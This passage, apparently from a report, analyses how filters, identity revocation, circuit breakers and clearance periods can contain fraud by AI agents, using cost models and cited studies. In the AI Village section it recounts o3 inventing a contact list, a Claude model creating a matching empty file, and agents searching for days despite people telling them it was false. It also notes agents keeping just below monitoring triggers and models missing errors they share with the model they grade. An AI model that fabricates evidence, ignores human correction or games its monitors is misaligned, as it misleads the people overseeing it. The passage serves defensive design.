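The calculations so far assume that each attempt has its own 10% chance of getting past the filter. A real filter may instead always miss some kinds of fraud. If it always caught nine kinds out of ten and always missed the tenth, its recall would still be 90% when offenders tried each kind equally often. But one offender could try the kinds in turn and would need at most two identities to find the kind it misses, even with revocation at the fifth catch. Every later attempt of that kind would succeed without raising an alarm. Two identities at $5.56 each would pay for themselves after two successes.

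A second filter helps less if it tends to miss the same harmful acts as the first. Two independent filters that each miss 10% of harmful acts would together miss 1%. If the second missed half of what got past the first, together they would miss 5%.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. When one model graded another, it also tended to mark the errors they shared as correct. A filter could likewise miss an agent's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones.

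These tests used exam questions, but models that write software also fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

#### How little copies add

A standard formula converts correlated agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

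effective number = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model when they forecast the answers to questions, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation between different models was about 0.40, so ten of them were worth about 2.2. If the wholesale company used 200 copies of one model to check one another's orders, and their errors were as correlated as those of the copies in the study, they would be worth about 1.5 independent checkers.

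Buying models from several companies may not help much. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied AI agents in financial markets and found that two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company. It leaves open whether this is true outside finance.

Mixing models didn't prevent a shared failure in the AI Village, an experiment in which agents from several companies work together online. Reid and colleagues describe how OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and a Claude model then created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The operator eventually banned o3 after months of similar behaviour, but the ban applied only to the operator's own platform.

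#### What this does to revocation

When agents share a fault, the harm can come all at once. If each of the wholesale company's 200 agents independently had a 1% chance of going wrong on any day, about two would fail each day and place about 100 bad orders in total. If they all had the same fault and it appeared on one day in a hundred, the long-run average would be the same, but that day would bring 10,000 bad orders. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one input can affect every agent built on the same model, so a single web page could cause this.

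Investigating agents and revoking their identities one by one would be too slow. Reid and colleagues recommend circuit breakers, which automatically slow or pause activity when a measure such as total spending gets too high. They advise keeping the exact triggers secret so that agents can't stay just below them.

Many agents can also trigger false alarms at once. If the company opened a new warehouse, a filter might flag every order to the unfamiliar address, and all 200 agents could reach their limit that morning. When many agents with one owner trigger the same alarm, the supplier should pause their orders and contact the owner before asking an issuer to revoke anything.

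### Late attribution and falling prices

The combined approach costs the offender so much because the service links every catch to the right identity and acts at once. If the offender could make 50 more attempts at other services before they refused the identity, and their filters were equally good, five of those attempts would succeed. The identity would then earn about $56, ten times as much as without them. If the service linked only one catch in five to the right identity, it would revoke the identity after 25 catches instead of five, and the offender would earn about $28.

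Attribution is likely to get harder as more people use hosted agents. Meta's personal agent, Muse, browses from its own virtual machine in the cloud, and 99.3% of the requests in DataDome's sample came from cloud and content-delivery networks. A site that blocked those networks could turn away thousands of unrelated users.

The price of an identity can also be much lower than a service expects. *Identity Amortization* (2026) shows what happens when an attacker shares one resource among many identities:

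overestimate of the price = (K + c) ÷ (K/m + c)

K is the cost of the shared resource, m is the number of identities that can use it, and c is the additional cost of each identity. Suppose a service thinks each new identity requires a $5.90 SIM card and 10 cents for registration. At $6 per identity, fraud would be unprofitable. But if a vendor can use one card to verify 100 identities across different services, each identity costs about 16 cents, and the service's estimate is about 38 times too high.

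One response is to require computation to keep an identity active. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) describes a system in which every identity must complete a new calculation by a common deadline in each period. An attacker can't prepare the answer early, share it among identities or finish sooner by using more processors. In tests, one processor core could keep one identity active this way, compared with about 80,000 when each identity only had to send a signed message.

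An attacker needs at least s × T ÷ A units of computing time to keep s identities active for T periods, where A is how many times faster the attacker's hardware is than an honest participant's. One unit is the time an honest participant spends on one identity in one period. Keeping 1,000 identities for 30 periods on hardware five times as fast would take at least 6,000 units. This would have hurt the Twitter account sellers, who kept accounts for about a month before selling them. But a fraudster who uses an identity for an hour spends computing time for only one period, while an honest agent spends it for as long as it works.

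### When the first act can't be undone

Small thefts give a service time to collect evidence. If one success earned $10,000 instead of $10, the offender would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once before the fifth catch and would earn an average of $5,556 per identity. A deposit of that size for each of the wholesale company's 200 agents would tie up $1.1 million. An agent that deletes the only copy of a customer's records may earn nobody anything, so no price would deter it.

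Revocation can still prevent this kind of harm if there is a delay between an agent's decision and its effect. In a design by Ramil and colleagues, each action waits for a fixed period, and the system checks again for revocations before carrying out the action. They prove that, under their assumptions, this stops an action if somebody submitted the agent's revocation before the wait began. Without the wait, the action could run before the system had recorded the revocation. A longer wait could also give people time to notice a suspicious action and revoke the agent before the action takes effect.

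A waiting period would work for many purchases. In the model with revocation alone, an agent places an average of 60 fraudulent orders, which would take a little over a day at 50 orders a day. A supplier that held new customers' orders for two days could cancel most of the fraudulent ones before shipping, but honest new customers would also have to wait.

Reid and colleagues recommend clearance periods of this kind for deals between organisations, because neither side can reverse such a deal alone. In one of their examples, a company mistakenly lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A clearance period would have given the company time to cancel, but without one its practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

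A clearance period can't recover confidential data that an agent has already sent to a stranger, so the company has to block the message or keep the data away from the agent.

### Four settings compared

The best arrangement depends on who controls the agents and how easily an offender can get a new identity. The table compares filters and revocation on the four measures of scale.

| Setting | Enforcement cost | Harm let through | Innocent parties hit | Coverage |
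|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one company | Revocation is cheap, but filters create more human reviews as agents multiply | Revocation stops repeats, and a filter can stop a first act | Few, because the company can restore an agent quickly | Both reach every agent the company knows about |
| Platform with verified customers | An identity check for each customer, plus a filter on every action | Together, they can make small frauds unprofitable | A wrongful ban can halt a customer's business | Both reach every customer, but only on that platform |
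| Open web | The filter's work grows with traffic | Mostly whatever the filter misses, since offenders can return cheaply | Filters obstruct honest visitors, and blocking a provider hits all its users | Filters reach every visitor, but revocation reaches only identifiable agents |
| Permissionless market | Revocation achieves little, however cheap it is | Limits on money at risk matter more than either approach | Honest newcomers can trade very little | Limits reach everyone who trades through the system |

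#### Inside one company

Revocation works best where the company decides which agents get an identity, because a rogue agent can't buy another one. Microsoft is extending its agent identities to agents built on other companies' platforms, including those of Amazon, Google and Salesforce, so that one administrator can revoke any of them. It has also announced controls that restrict a risky agent on an employee's computer without locking out the employee. The company still has to find any agents that employees installed without telling anyone, and Microsoft is adding tools for this.

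Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking an agent's authority at every important step and shutting down its sub-agents when it stops. Each agent should also have a time limit, and the company should cap how many sub-agents can run at once. These controls are easy to automate, so adding agents takes little extra work.

Human review is harder to expand. If each agent took 1,000 actions a day and 0.1% of them triggered false alarms, 200 agents would produce 200 false alarms a day. At five minutes per check, the company would need two full-time reviewers, and 2,000 agents would require about 20. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when alarms exceed it. A company can also insert known errors to test whether its reviewers are paying attention.

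#### A platform with verified customers

A marketplace that verifies companies can make it expensive for banned sellers to return. If a new identity cost a banned seller $300, frauds worth $10 each would be unprofitable even if the platform revoked an identity only after catching 269 of them. The platform can therefore investigate properly and still deter small frauds, although waiting that long would let about 30 succeed. A fraud worth $10,000 would still be profitable under that rule.

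The platform can also combine evidence from separate suppliers to find patterns that each would miss alone. A fraudster who places one small order with each of forty suppliers is easier to recognise if all forty orders pass through one marketplace. For arrangements between organisations, Reid and colleagues recommend a tamper-evident log in which each company signs the records of its own agents' actions. They also want participants to report incidents to one another and test their agents together. A single rulebook makes these measures possible, but a seller banned from one marketplace can still go to another.

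#### The open web

A website that accepts strangers often requires only a text-message code, which costs about 26 cents for an American number. If the site revoked an offender's identity at the fifth catch, the offender would still profit whenever a successful act earned more than 47 cents. That might deter some spam, but not laptop fraud. The site therefore has to rely mostly on the filter, along with limits on what a newcomer can order.

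Filtering can be stricter on some pages than on others. In DataDome's sample, only 8.9% of Muse's requests reached sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms, so a site that reserved its slowest and most expensive checks for those requests would run them about one-eleventh as often as if it checked every request.

Revocation would be more useful if more agents had identities, but somebody would have to issue them. Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform can identify its own agents but has no incentive to issue identities to agents it doesn't control. Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free certificates, but nobody has set up an equivalent for agents. Even with such an issuer, some services would not learn that an identity had been revoked, so Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat unknown agents as potentially hostile and limit how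 much they risk on each one.

#### A permissionless market

Where identities cost almost nothing, a market has to rely on limits such as the cap on money at risk in AgentValve, the payment system designed by Zhang and colleagues. Fake identities don't raise that cap, but it can still rise as the number of honest agents grows. If a million honest agents each extended $10 directly to one dishonest seller, the money at risk could reach $10 million. The design also requires honest buyers to report results on time and help settle payments that nobody has reported on. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to reward them.

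Reputation systems don't yet fill the gap. Reid and colleagues say that a reliable one would have to prevent fake identities from inflating scores and counter AI agents' tendency to pass on praise more readily than criticism, and that no system in use does both. A fraud that spreads between markets is also hard to stop, because no single operator can pause every market. Until someone can, buyers can limit their losses by holding payment until delivery or placing only small orders with new sellers.
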